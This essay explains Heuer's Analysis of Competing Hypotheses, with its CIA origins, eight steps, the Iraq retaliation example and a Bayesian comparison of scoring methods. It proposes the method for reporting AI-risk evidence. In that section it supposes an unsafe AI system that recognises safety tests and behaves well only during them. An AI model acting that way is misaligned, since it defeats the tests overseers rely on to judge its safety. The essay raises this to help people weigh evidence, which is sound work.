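# Analysis of competing hypotheses as a way to report evidence about AI risk

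## What the method is and why it was invented

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for judging several rival explanations at once against the evidence. The analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side, and marks in each cell how well the item fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. The procedure has eight steps, and the matrix is its core.

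Richards J. Heuer Jr., an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised ACH for intelligence analysts, who must judge what a foreign government is doing or will do next from reports that are incomplete and sometimes deliberately false. He used "hypothesis" broadly, for any possible explanation or conclusion that an analyst can test against evidence, so a hypothesis may concern the future as well as the past. In his worked example, the hypotheses are about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993.

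### The habit Heuer wanted to correct

Heuer (1999) suggested in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that most analysts begin with the answer that looks most likely to them. They collect information, sort it by whether it supports that answer, and accept the answer if the fit is reasonable. The more careful ones then take a quick look at the alternatives. Heuer called this "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing all the options to find the best.

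He had no count of how often analysts work this way and relied on his own experience and conversations with colleagues. The book's introduction, by the CIA veteran Jack Davis, includes some related evidence. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996, read many of its published papers and judged that about a third gave no discernible argument for their conclusions and another third gave a flawed one. This is consistent with satisficing, but poor argument can have other causes.

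Satisficing saves time, and Heuer conceded that it usually gives the right answer. But when the first answer is wrong, the analyst will have difficulty finding out. People tend to see what they are looking for, so they miss information that might have suggested another answer. Most evidence also fits more than one hypothesis. Heuer's example is the lists of warning signs that analysts keep for a military attack. A government might move troops towards a border because it plans to invade, or because it is bluffing to gain diplomatic leverage. An analyst who considers only invasion counts every movement as support and grows more confident, although the movements may not show whether the threat is real.

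Heuer's experimental evidence for the habit came from the psychologist Peter Wason. In 1960 Wason gave 29 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule that had produced it. They could propose as many other sequences as they liked, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit the rule. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" might propose 8-10-14, be told it fit, and take this as confirmation. But the rule was any three ascending numbers. To discover the mistake, the person had to try a sequence that broke their suspected rule, such as three ascending odd numbers. Only six of the 29 got the rule right with their first answer, and none of 51 did when another researcher repeated the task.

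The puzzle is unusually misleading because 2-4-6 fits a very large number of rules, so almost any guess will collect confirmations. Heuer thought that intelligence problems are often like this. But he pointed out that a piece of intelligence usually makes a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out, whereas in the puzzle one counterexample is enough to disprove a hypothesis.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for the answer one already holds. The term covers several behaviours. Dhami and colleagues (2019) include judging a hypothesis by its supporting evidence while neglecting the evidence that conflicts with it, and not lowering one's confidence enough when supporting evidence turns out to be false. A person might show one of these and not the other, so an experimenter testing whether ACH reduces confirmation bias first has to choose which behaviour to measure.

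Heuer thought that collecting more information does not solve the problem. He cited a study of medical diagnosis by Arthur Elstein and colleagues, in which doctors who described their method as thorough data collection were significantly less accurate than doctors who described other strategies, such as forming and testing hypotheses. Taking a more thorough history and examining the patient more thoroughly did not make diagnoses more accurate either. On this view, an analyst needs a way to pick out the few items that help in choosing between hypotheses.

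### Diagnosticity and the example of a fever

Heuer used the term "diagnosticity" for how well an item of evidence distinguishes the hypotheses from one another. His example was a high temperature, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause it.

Probability theory expresses the idea in numbers. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to a clinic, of whom 150 have flu, 50 have tonsillitis and 800 are healthy. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, so the priors here are 15%, 5% and 80%. Of the people with flu, 80% have a fever, as do 80% of those with tonsillitis and 5% of the healthy. These percentages are likelihoods. A likelihood, written P(E|H), is the probability of seeing an item of evidence E if a hypothesis H is true.

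| | Flu | Tonsillitis | Not ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| People, out of 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 800 |
| Likelihood of a fever | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| People with a fever | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Posterior, given a fever | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Of the 200 people at the clinic with a fever, 120 have flu, so the probability that a feverish patient has flu is 120/200, or 60%. This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. It is easy to confuse with the likelihood, which here is the probability that a flu patient has a fever, or 80%.

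The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity. It is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another. For a fever, the ratio for flu against good health is 80/5, or 16, and the ratio for tonsillitis against good health is the same. The fever therefore raises the probability that the patient is ill from 20% to 80%. The ratio for flu against tonsillitis is 80/80, or 1, which means the fever has no diagnosticity between them. Flu remains three times as probable as tonsillitis, as it was before the doctor took the temperature. Pus on the tonsils would distinguish the two illnesses better. If 60% of tonsillitis patients had it and only 2% of flu patients did, the ratio would be 30 in favour of tonsillitis.

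In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his book that sets out the procedure, Heuer told analysts they could fill a cell with a plus or a minus, or with letters for "consistent" and "inconsistent". As a refinement, they could instead enter the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

Heuer's procedure has no step in which analysts explicitly estimate the prior probability of each hypothesis. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the National Research Council's review of what the behavioural sciences could offer US intelligence agencies, includes this among its objections. In the clinic example, an analyst whose matrix held only the fever would rank flu and tonsillitis equally, although flu is three times as probable, entirely because of its higher prior. Heuer did ask analysts to list their assumptions and background knowledge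 along with the evidence, so a careful analyst could add a row for how common each illness is.

Forensic scientists use the same idea. *Probative value of evidence*, a guide from the University of Dundee, defines the value of a piece of evidence as how well it can discriminate between competing propositions. The expert tells the court how well the evidence does this, and the court, which has heard all the other evidence, decides which proposition is true.

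### From internal articles to official practice

Heuer came to the psychology of judgment late in his career. After a degree in philosophy, he joined the CIA in 1951 and spent 24 years in its operations directorate, which runs spies, before moving to the analytic side in 1975. Davis traces Heuer's interest in method partly to a master's degree in international relations and partly to the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whose honesty CIA officers disputed for years. Heuer retired in 1979 as head of a methodology unit. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of articles for internal use, many of them after he retired, and the CIA published revised versions as the 1999 book.

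In *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, a talk to a conference of intelligence officials, Heuer (2007) said that he had developed ACH more than 20 years earlier to analyse deception, which was also the central issue in the Nosenko case. He illustrated its use with India's 1998 nuclear test, which took US intelligence by surprise. In 1995–96 India had done little to hide its preparations for a test, and the United States noticed them and pressed India to cancel. In 1998 analysts assumed that they would again see any preparations, saw none, and concluded that no test was near. Heuer argued that if they had used ACH, they would have considered the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the signs. A lack of visible preparation is roughly what one would expect under that hypothesis too, so it was only weak evidence that no test was near.

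Heuer first claimed flatly that the failure would not have happened with ACH, then claimed more modestly that analysts would at least have been more alert to deception. The modest claim is easier to accept, because it is easy to know in hindsight which hypothesis belonged in the matrix, and a matrix that included it would not have ruled out either hypothesis.

For most of this time the method was optional. Davis wrote in 1999 that some CIA analysts followed all eight steps but that more of them borrowed parts, especially the practice of using evidence to challenge the hypothesis they favored. Analysts came under pressure to do more because US agencies had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had wrongly judged, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Dhami and colleagues note that confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the misjudgment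 about Iraq.

Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. One section requires the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" (commonly called "red-team analysis") of their conclusions where appropriate. Another requires someone to check that finished reports are objective, draw on all available sources and meet "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Neither section names ACH or structured analytic techniques, the written step-by-step methods that agencies teach to guard against bias. The wording is looser than some later accounts suggest when they credit the law with making these techniques compulsory.

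The agencies supplied the particular methods themselves. By March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had issued a *Tradecraft Primer* for its basic courses, as a companion to one from the CIA's training school for analysts. The 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists ACH among its techniques and recommends it as highly effective for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence for this. By then analysts could also use software that led them through the matrix, and the public could download it for free. In 2011 the National Research Council described ACH as perhaps the best-known of the structured techniques, and found that introductory classes across the intelligence agencies taught such techniques.

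US intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques much faster than they tested them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* is a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US government. Drawing on interviews from 2014 with managers, analysts and methodologists, it found that none of the agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Advocates mostly argued from "face validity", meaning that a technique designed to counter a known error, which seems to counter it, is probably worth having. This is a reasonable ground for trying a method but weak evidence that its results can be trusted.

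### Why the method might suit AI risk

People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence often report a single probability of catastrophe, such as 10%. A reader cannot tell from the number which evidence it rests on, or whether that evidence fits the opposite view just as well. Two researchers may both say 10%, one because of experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers and the other because of a general argument about machines more capable than people. A new experiment might change the first estimate a great deal and the second hardly at all. Some evidence also fits both hypotheses. An AI system that behaves well in every safety test may be safe, or it may be unsafe but able to recognise a test and behave accordingly. An ACH matrix would put these two hypotheses side by side, and the analyst would judge the test results against each. Many CIA users of ACH told Heuer that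 they valued it most for finding out why they disagreed with other analysts, since two people who fill in the same matrix can see which cells they marked differently. ACH seems worth trying on AI risk for the same reason, because informed people give very different probabilities.

Whether to try the method depends on two questions. Do people who use it reason with less bias or reach more accurate judgments than people who do not? And if someone drew up such a table for AI catastrophe, what would a reader learn from it, and what would it hide?

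## Building the matrix, step by step

Both questions depend on how an analyst fills in the table. Heuer's example was whether Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, would retaliate after the United States bombed Iraq in 1993 in response to an Iraqi plot to kill the former president George H. W. Bush. Heuer made up the evidence and the ratings, so the example illustrates the procedure but is no guide to what Iraq intended. He discussed it only under the third step, but his other instructions are easy to apply to it.

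### Step 1: list the hypotheses

The analyst starts by writing down every outcome or explanation that might be true, because careful rating will not find an answer that was left out of the table. Heuer advised doing this in a group of people with different backgrounds, since individuals are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He cited three years of research by Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma. The group should finish collecting ideas before anyone argues about how likely they are.

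The Iraqi question has three hypotheses: Iraq will not retaliate, it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, or it is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps against CIA installations. The list omits retaliation by Iraq's armed forces, such as firing at American aircraft. The hypotheses also overlap, since a government could sponsor small attacks while planning a large one. Pope and Jøsang (2005) reuse the example in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic (ACH-SL)*, conference slides on a more mathematical version of the method, and require that exactly one hypothesis be true. They define a minor response as one that Iraq sponsors without direct involvement, and a major one as an act that Iraq carries out itself. These definitions separate the two better, but a strike by the Iraqi army still fits none of the three hypotheses.

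A group usually has more hypotheses than it can examine, so it has to drop some. The common mistake is to drop one because nobody has evidence for it. Heuer called such a hypothesis unproven, and called a hypothesis disproved when analysts have positive evidence against it. If no report mentions Iraqi preparations for a major attack, the hypothesis that Iraq is planning one is unproven. If analysts had good evidence that Iraq had no agents abroad who could carry out such an attack, the hypothesis would be close to disproved. An analyst who discards an unproven hypothesis stops looking for evidence that might support it, and so will probably not find any. Heuer's rule was to keep unproven hypotheses until evidence disproves them. The rule matters most when the other side may be hiding something, as with India's nuclear test.

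Evidence has lowered the probability of a disproved hypothesis, whereas an unproven one still has roughly the probability it started with. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, translated the method into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. They give both kinds of hypothesis a probability near zero and distinguish them by whether any evidence is attached. That probability seems too low for unproven hypotheses, some of which may have been quite likely from the start.

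Heuer thought analysts should consider more hypotheses when the uncertainty is greater or the decision matters more, but that more than seven may be unmanageable. He cited no experiment for that limit, but the work does grow quickly. With 20 items of evidence, three hypotheses need 60 ratings and seven need 140. The number of pairs of hypotheses for the evidence to separate grows faster, from three pairs with three hypotheses to 21 with seven and 45 with ten. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) cites research suggesting that people find it difficult to handle four variables at once and almost impossible to handle five. A written table helps because the analyst can consider one cell at a time. Someone with more than seven hypotheses can group several together for a first pass and split the group later if it is not rejected.

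### Step 2: list the evidence and the assumptions

The analyst first lists evidence that bears on the whole question, then takes each hypothesis in turn and asks what would be visible, or missing, if it were true. Different hypotheses prompt different searches. An analyst considering the hypothesis of a major Iraqi attack would look for Iraqi agents near American buildings, but one who expected no retaliation might never do so. The absence of something a hypothesis predicts also belongs in the list. One of the six items in the Iraqi example is that Iraq launched no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War.

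Two of the six items are the analyst's own assumptions, which Heuer counted as evidence. One is that Iraq would not want to provoke another war with the United States, and the other is that Saddam would lose face with his own people if he did nothing. An analyst who lists only intelligence reports leaves such assumptions out of the table, but they may still decide the answer without anyone having examined them. Labeling them as assumptions helps readers avoid mistaking them for reports.

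An analyst can also count an assumption twice. They might begin by thinking retaliation likely because Saddam cannot afford to look weak, then also enter loss of face as a row. To avoid this, Pope and Jøsang recommend giving every hypothesis the same prior when the event can happen only once and no past frequencies exist, and entering any reason for favouring one of them as a row. This makes the reasons visible, but the priors then depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Two of the three Iraqi hypotheses involve retaliation, so equal priors make retaliation 67% likely before the analyst looks at any evidence. With a single hypothesis for all retaliation, the figure would be 50%.

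### Step 3: rate the evidence across the rows

The analyst now draws the table and rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis before going on to the next item. Heuer thought this was perhaps the most important step and the one people were most likely to misunderstand, because it reverses the habit of starting from a favoured hypothesis. Working across a row makes the analyst notice when an item fits other hypotheses as well as it fits the favoured one.

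In the table below, a plus means the item is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus means it is inconsistent, and a double minus means it is a very strong argument against the hypothesis. Heuer explained his ratings for E1, E4 and E6. The ratings for E2, E3 and E5 are illustrative.

| Evidence | H1: Iraq will not retaliate | H2: Iraq will sponsor minor terrorist actions | H3: Iraq is planning a major terrorist attack |
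|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Saddam says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| E2. Iraq launched no terrorist offensive in the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| E3. Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke another war | + | + | − |
| E4. Iraqi agent radio broadcasts become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
| E5. Iraqi embassies receive orders to tighten security | − | + | + |
| E6. Assumption: Saddam would lose face if he did not retaliate | −− | + | + |

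Saddam's public statement (E1) has no diagnosticity. Heuer gave it no credence, because Saddam might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and then do nothing. The radio broadcasts (E4) have diagnosticity, since an increase is more likely if Iraq plans to retaliate than if it does not. They do not help distinguish a minor attack from a major one, because the agents would need instructions for either.

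The loss of face (E6) is the strongest item against the hypothesis that Iraq will not retaliate. Heuer called it a "linchpin assumption" that drives the conclusion towards one of the other two hypotheses. No report supports it. It is the analyst's belief about Saddam's position at home, and it affects the result more than any observation in the table.

The reasoning behind the other ratings is less firm. A government that avoided terrorism during a full-scale war seems unlikely to mount a major attack after one air raid, and unlikely to want the war that might follow. Both items count against a major attack, but neither counts much against small, deniable ones. Tighter security at embassies might mean that Iraq expects reprisals for something it is about to do. But Pope and Jøsang point out that Iraqi embassies also take precautions because of threats from inside Iraq, such as Shi'ite uprisings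 and Kurdish guerrillas. A government that has just been through an air raid might also tighten security even if it planned no retaliation, so the minus under "will not retaliate" is weak.

A common mistake in this step is to judge the posterior instead of the likelihood. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example by Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and conclude that the country probably has a nuclear programme, because they associate the gas with uranium enrichment. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so it is fairly likely to turn up in an oil-producing country with no such programme. An analyst who asks how probable krypton would be without enrichment has a reason to look for other uses of the gas.

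The invented matrix that Valtorta and colleagues use to explain the method has a similar fault. The question is whether terrorists will attack oil facilities around the Iranian city of Abadan, and one of the five hypotheses is that there will be no attack. They mark all seven items of evidence, including the daily capacity of Abadan's refinery, as inconsistent with no attack, so this hypothesis has the most minuses. But the refinery had the same capacity on all the days when nobody attacked it. Only one of the seven items, a wiretapped conversation about destroying oil facilities, is a sign that anyone is planning an attack. The rest are standing facts or general claims, such as that terrorists can more easily infiltrate an area near a border.

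Asking how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis can also mislead, especially when the item is a cause of the outcome rather than a sign of it. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would regard Soviet missiles in Cuba as a grave threat. He probably meant to make the Soviet Union less likely to send them, but an analyst might treat the warning as evidence for missiles, reasoning that he was more likely to give it if they were on their way. For causes, Pope and Jøsang recommend asking how probable the hypothesis is with the cause and without it. An analyst who knows the prior can convert one kind of answer into the other, so the choice depends on which question people answer more reliably. In the Iraqi table, the desire to avoid a war and the fear of losing face are causes, while the broadcasts are a sign.

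Heuer gives analysts the option of entering likelihoods instead of marks. An analyst might estimate a 20% chance of increased broadcasts if Iraq is not going to retaliate, 60% if it is going to sponsor minor actions and 70% if it is planning a major attack. Unlike marks, these invented numbers show how large the differences are. Valtorta and colleagues give the example of an item with a 70% likelihood if a hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 70. An analyst using marks might enter the same plus and minus for an item with likelihoods of 70% and 30%, where the ratio is only about 2.3.

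Assigning probabilities can also show that a row that looks useless is informative. Evidence can deserve a plus under two hypotheses and still be more likely under one of them. If Saddam would promise restraint 90% of the time when he meant it and 45% of the time when he did not, the promise would be consistent with every hypothesis but would still favour no retaliation by two to one. Heuer's row of pluses is right only if Saddam would be about equally likely to make the promise whether or not he meant it. However, the analyst usually has to guess the numbers, and a guess of 60% can look like a measurement.

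Heuer suggested that an analyst can also note in the table how important each item is and how easily somebody could conceal or fake it. Saddam could easily fake his public statement. Faking a burst of radio traffic would take more effort, but a government that knew others were listening could do it.

### Step 4: refine the table

After filling in the cells, the analyst reconsiders the hypotheses. Some may need rewording or splitting, and others may be missing. The Iraqi table, for example, lacks an open military response, which could be added now. Heuer suggested considering whether to combine two hypotheses when almost no evidence distinguishes them. In this table, only two items, the restraint of 1991 and the wish to avoid war, distinguish a minor attack from a major one. If the analyst stopped trusting those items, the two columns would be identical, and the analyst could say only that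 Iraq was likely to retaliate in some way.

The analyst also deletes items that have no diagnosticity, such as Saddam's public statement. In the Abadan matrix, the item that terrorists prefer a target near a road should be deleted too, since it has a minus under all five hypotheses. Deleting such items does not change the ranking, because they count equally for or against every hypothesis, but the shorter table makes the analyst less likely to mistake a large amount of evidence for strong evidence.

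Heuer told analysts to keep the deleted items in a separate list, as a record of what they had considered. Diagnosticity depends on the hypotheses in the table, so a deleted item may become useful again if the analyst adds a hypothesis. Saddam's promise, for example, may become useful if the analyst adds the hypothesis that Iraq will strike back openly with its army. A leader who intends to take public revenge has less reason to promise restraint first, although he might do it to achieve surprise. Readers who remember the promise from the news can also check the list and see that the analyst did not overlook it.

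The opposite mistake is to leave out something that affects the judgment. If an analyst thinks a hypothesis is unlikely for reasons that aren't in the table, they should add those reasons as new rows.

### Step 5: rank the hypotheses by working down the columns

The analyst considers each hypothesis as a whole only at this step, and tries to reject it. Heuer thought that one inconsistent item might be enough to reject a hypothesis, so the ranking depends mostly on the minuses. The pluses matter much less because anyone can list plenty of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis.

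In the Iraqi table, if a double minus counts as two, the hypothesis of no retaliation has four minuses, a major attack has two and minor terrorist actions have none. An analyst would rank minor actions first. Heuer regarded this count as only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a mark cannot record degrees of inconsistency. Later versions of the method weight the ratings and add them up, which creates other problems.

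A hypothesis can also avoid minuses because it is vague. "Some minor terrorist actions" covers anything from a threatening parcel to a car bomb, at any time and in any country, so it is hard to think of evidence inconsistent with all of that. The other two hypotheses are easier to contradict. An analyst who sees a column with no minuses should ask what evidence would have produced one.

Heuer insisted that the analyst makes the decision and that the matrix is only an aid to thinking. He held that if the ranking seems wrong to the analyst, an important factor is missing and should be added. This is reasonable, since a table of six rows cannot hold everything an expert knows, but it weakens the protection against confirmation bias. An analyst who was sure from the start that Iraq would do nothing could keep adding reasons for restraint until the table supported that view. The procedure cannot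 prevent this, although a colleague can see the added rows and question them.

Heuer also expected that analysts at this stage would often realise their judgment depends on very few items, and not on the mass of information they thought they were using. They would tend to give the alternatives more weight than before, because they had spent time on hypotheses they would otherwise have ignored. He thought the resulting drop in confidence often reflected the evidence more accurately.

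### Step 6: test what happens if a key item is wrong

The analyst next takes the few items that determine the ranking and considers what would follow if each were false, misleading or open to another interpretation. Heuer observed that when analysis goes wrong, it is often because nobody challenged a key assumption. Analysts have too many assumptions to question them all, and the matrix helps them pick out the ones that matter to the ranking.

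One way to do this is to remove items and count the minuses again. In the Iraqi table the results are as follows.

| Items in the table | No retaliation | Minor terrorist actions | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Without loss of face | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without loss of face and broadcasts | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Without loss of face, broadcasts and embassy security | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Minor terrorist actions remain at the top throughout, but the other hypotheses change position. If analysts drop the assumption about losing face, the no-retaliation hypothesis moves from least likely to a tie with a major attack. If they also drop the broadcasts and the embassy orders, no evidence is left against it, and it ties with minor actions. The forecast that Iraq will retaliate therefore depends on one belief about Saddam and two signs that might have innocent explanations.

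An analyst who removed one item at a time would miss this, because no single removal makes "no retaliation" tie with "minor actions". The broadcasts and the embassy orders could easily be misleading together, since Iraq might have put both its agents and its embassies on alert simply because of the bombing. Items that share a source or a possible cause should be removed together.

An analyst who removes an item assumes it has no value as evidence, but sometimes the truth may be the reverse of what they believed. If Saddam could present restraint to Iraqis as a sign of strength, loss of face would no longer be a reason for retaliation, and his position at home might become a reason against it. The analyst would then need to rate the item again under every hypothesis. Pope and Jøsang recommend considering from the start what each item would imply if true and if false, so that a change in the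 facts does not make the whole table obsolete.

The test also helps analysts decide what to check. Heuer suggested going back to original source material where possible, instead of relying on someone else's interpretation. For the Iraqi question, this would mean checking the broadcast records to see how unusual the increase was. He also suggested considering whether the other side knew about the source and could have manipulated it.

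### Step 7: report on all the hypotheses

The analyst reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the top-ranked one. A reader planning security for CIA buildings needs to know whether the chance of a major attack is 2% or 20%, even if minor actions are more likely. The report should also identify the assumptions its conclusion depends on. In the Iraq example, it should state that the forecast of retaliation relies heavily on a belief about how much Saddam fears losing face.

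In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer claimed that the matrix leaves an audit trail, a record of what evidence the analyst used and how they interpreted it. A disagreement between colleagues might be much harder to locate in an essay. The audit trail was also his reason for recommending the full eight-step procedure for controversial issues. He thought analysts with enough practice could absorb the main ideas into their ordinary thinking and skip the steps on other questions.

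To leave a useful trail, the analyst should write a sentence explaining each rating. This takes longer, but it lets a colleague check the reasoning as well as the mark. A colleague who sees only a minus for embassy security cannot tell whether the analyst considered that Iraq might fear another air raid. The analyst should also keep earlier versions of the table, because the final one will not show whether somebody added rows after seeing an unwelcome ranking.

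### Step 8: name the milestones

Finally, the analyst writes down future observations that would significantly change the probabilities. According to Heuer's chapter, doing this in advance tells readers following the situation what to watch for and makes it harder for the analyst to explain away an awkward development.

A good milestone, like a good item of evidence, is diagnostic. Another speech by Saddam would be a poor choice, since his statements are about equally likely under every hypothesis. The arrest of Iraqi agents photographing a CIA building would be better, because it would be much more likely if Iraq were planning a major attack. If the radio broadcasts returned to their normal level without an attack, retaliation would seem less likely, though it might also mean that the agents already had their orders.

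The Iraqi hypotheses need a time limit before analysts can use milestones properly. "Iraq will not retaliate" has no end date, so a year without an attack would not confirm it, and an analyst who predicted retaliation could keep saying it was still to come. If the hypothesis were "Iraq will not retaliate within six months", analysts would know when to check it, and each month without an attack would count as evidence in its favour.

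## Adding up the evidence by inconsistency scores and by likelihood ratios

Counting minuses gives a rumour and an intercepted order the same weight. In 2004 Heuer worked with researchers at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory, on software that weights each item before adding up the columns. This program became the usual way to carry out ACH. Each hypothesis's column total is its inconsistency score, and the hypothesis with the lowest score ranks as most likely. Probability theory adds up evidence differently, and the two methods sometimes disagree.

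### How the software scores a matrix

The analyst first grades each row high, medium or low for the credibility of the item and its source, and separately for the item's relevance. They then mark each cell as very inconsistent (II), inconsistent (I), neutral or not applicable (N), consistent (C) or very consistent (CC). Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, reproduced the software's scoring for an experiment. The scoring works as follows.

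| Credibility and relevance | Points for I | Points for II |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 2 | 4 |
| One high, one medium | 1.5 | 3 |
| One high, one low | 1 | 2 |
| Both medium | 1 | 2 |
| One medium, one low | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Both low | 0.5 | 1 |

N, C and CC all earn zero, so evidence can count against a hypothesis but never for it.

The first version had only one weight per row. Heuer, Good and colleagues (2004), in *ACH0*, a draft technical note on the program, set an I at 0.5, 1 or 2 points for low, medium or high weight, and a II at twice as much. They pointed out one advantage of doubling the points at each step in weight: if an analyst moved every weight up a step, the ranking would stay the same. They added that other values would be easy to choose, and they offered no evidence that these match the strength of real evidence.

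### The Bayesian sum

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis as its prior times its likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

If an analyst writes this out for two hypotheses and divides one line by the other, P(E) cancels, because it is the same in both:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)]

The ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities is called their odds, so the formula means that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In the clinic example, the prior odds of flu against good health were 15 to 80 and the likelihood ratio for a fever was 16. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 1, which matches the 120 feverish flu patients and 40 feverish healthy people.

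For a second item of evidence, the analyst multiplies the new odds by that item's likelihood ratio. This works with the plain likelihoods only if the items are independent given each hypothesis. Suppose two informants report on whether a suspect belongs to a gang. Their reports are independent in this sense if, among suspects who are gang members, knowing one informant's report does not help predict the other's, and the same holds among suspects who are not. Accurate informants will still often agree, because they are describing the same person.

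Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio for item 1 + log ratio for item 2 + ...

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An item that doubles the odds counts as one bit, one that quadruples them as two, and one with no diagnosticity as zero. An analyst using Bayes' theorem can therefore also add up columns and compare the totals with the software's points.

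### A case where the two methods agree

In Karvetski and Mandel's experiment, each suspect in a graffiti case was either a gang member or a street artist with no gang. One case had three items of evidence. A police background check found it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. An informant graded F3 also called the suspect a street artist, but an informant graded A1 called the suspect a gang member. The grades come from the Admiralty code, which NATO uses for human sources. The letter gives the source's reliability and the number gives the credibility of the information. A1 means the source is completely reliable and the information is completely credible. F3 means the source's reliability can't be judged and the information is possibly true.

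In the worked example, the analyst gives the background check medium grades and marks it II under gang member, which adds 2 points. The F3 informant gets low grades and an I under gang member, which adds 0.5. The A1 informant gets high grades and a II under street artist, which adds 4. The gang member hypothesis has the lower total, 2.5 against 4.0 for street artist, so it ranks first.

The Bayesian calculation requires numbers in place of the words and codes. Karvetski and Mandel's example takes "likely" as 75% and supposes that F3 informants are right 55% of the time and A1 informants 95%. They use the background check as the prior, so the odds start at 3 to 1 for street artist. The F3 informant would say "street artist" 55% of the time about a street artist and 45% of the time about a gang member. This ratio of 1.22 raises the odds to 3.67 to 1. The A1 informant would say "gang member"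 95% of the time about a gang member and 5% of the time about a street artist, a ratio of 19 in favor of gang member. The final odds are 19 to 3.67, or about 5.2 to 1, for gang member, a probability of 84%.

| Item | Points against gang member | Points against street artist | Bits against gang member | Bits against street artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | 2.0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| F3 informant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
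| A1 informant | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Total | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.87 | 4.25 |

The points are close to the bits, partly by luck, since nobody at PARC chose the points to match these probabilities. This closeness helps explain how ACH can rank hypotheses sensibly. When there are two hypotheses and the marks are reasonable, an inconsistency score is a crude substitute for a sum of log likelihood ratios.

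The score does not show how probable the leading hypothesis is. The 2004 program tried to supply this with a second, "Normalized" score. It multiplied a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each I of medium weight, by 0.723 for each II of medium weight, and so on, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Since 0.723 is 0.85 squared, and the other multipliers are also powers of 0.85, this is the ordinary inconsistency score in another form and always produces the same ranking, apart from rounding. For the graffiti case it gives gang member 56%, against the Bayesian 84%. The program also offered multipliers of 0.82 and 0.78, which give 57% and 59%. Heuer and colleagues warned users not to confuse these percentages with a proper probabilistic model. (People who judged the graffiti cases in the experiment were also too close to 50–50, with or without ACH.)

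### A case where they disagree

Suppose the background check again finds it likely that the suspect is a street artist, but five informants, all graded F3, now say the suspect is a gang member, and they have not spoken to one another. In a survey of 82 intelligence experts that Karvetski and Mandel cite, the average estimate was that an F3 informant would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

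With the same marks as before, the check counts 2 points against gang member. Each informant counts 0.5 against street artist, for a total of 2.5. An analyst using ACH would rank gang member first. In the Bayesian calculation, each informant multiplies the odds on street artist by only 0.47/0.53:

3 × (0.47 / 0.53)^5 = 1.65

The odds are 1.65 to 1 for street artist, a probability of 62%.

| Item | Points against gang member | Points against street artist | Bits against gang member | Bits against street artist |
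|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | 2.0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Five F3 informants | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.87 |

Enough weak informants should outweigh the check if they are independent. In the software, four informants produce a tie and a fifth reverses the ranking, whereas Bayes' theorem requires ten.

The Bayesian answer also depends on its inputs. The participants in the experiment took "likely" to mean 68% on average, and with that number the probability of street artist falls to 54%. If F3 informants were right 56% of the time, gang member would be slightly more probable. Nobody knows a poor informant's reliability that precisely. An analyst who writes down 53% can vary it, see that the conclusion depends on it, and report that the case is close, but one who enters "low, low, inconsistent" has no number to vary.

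### Why the totals differ

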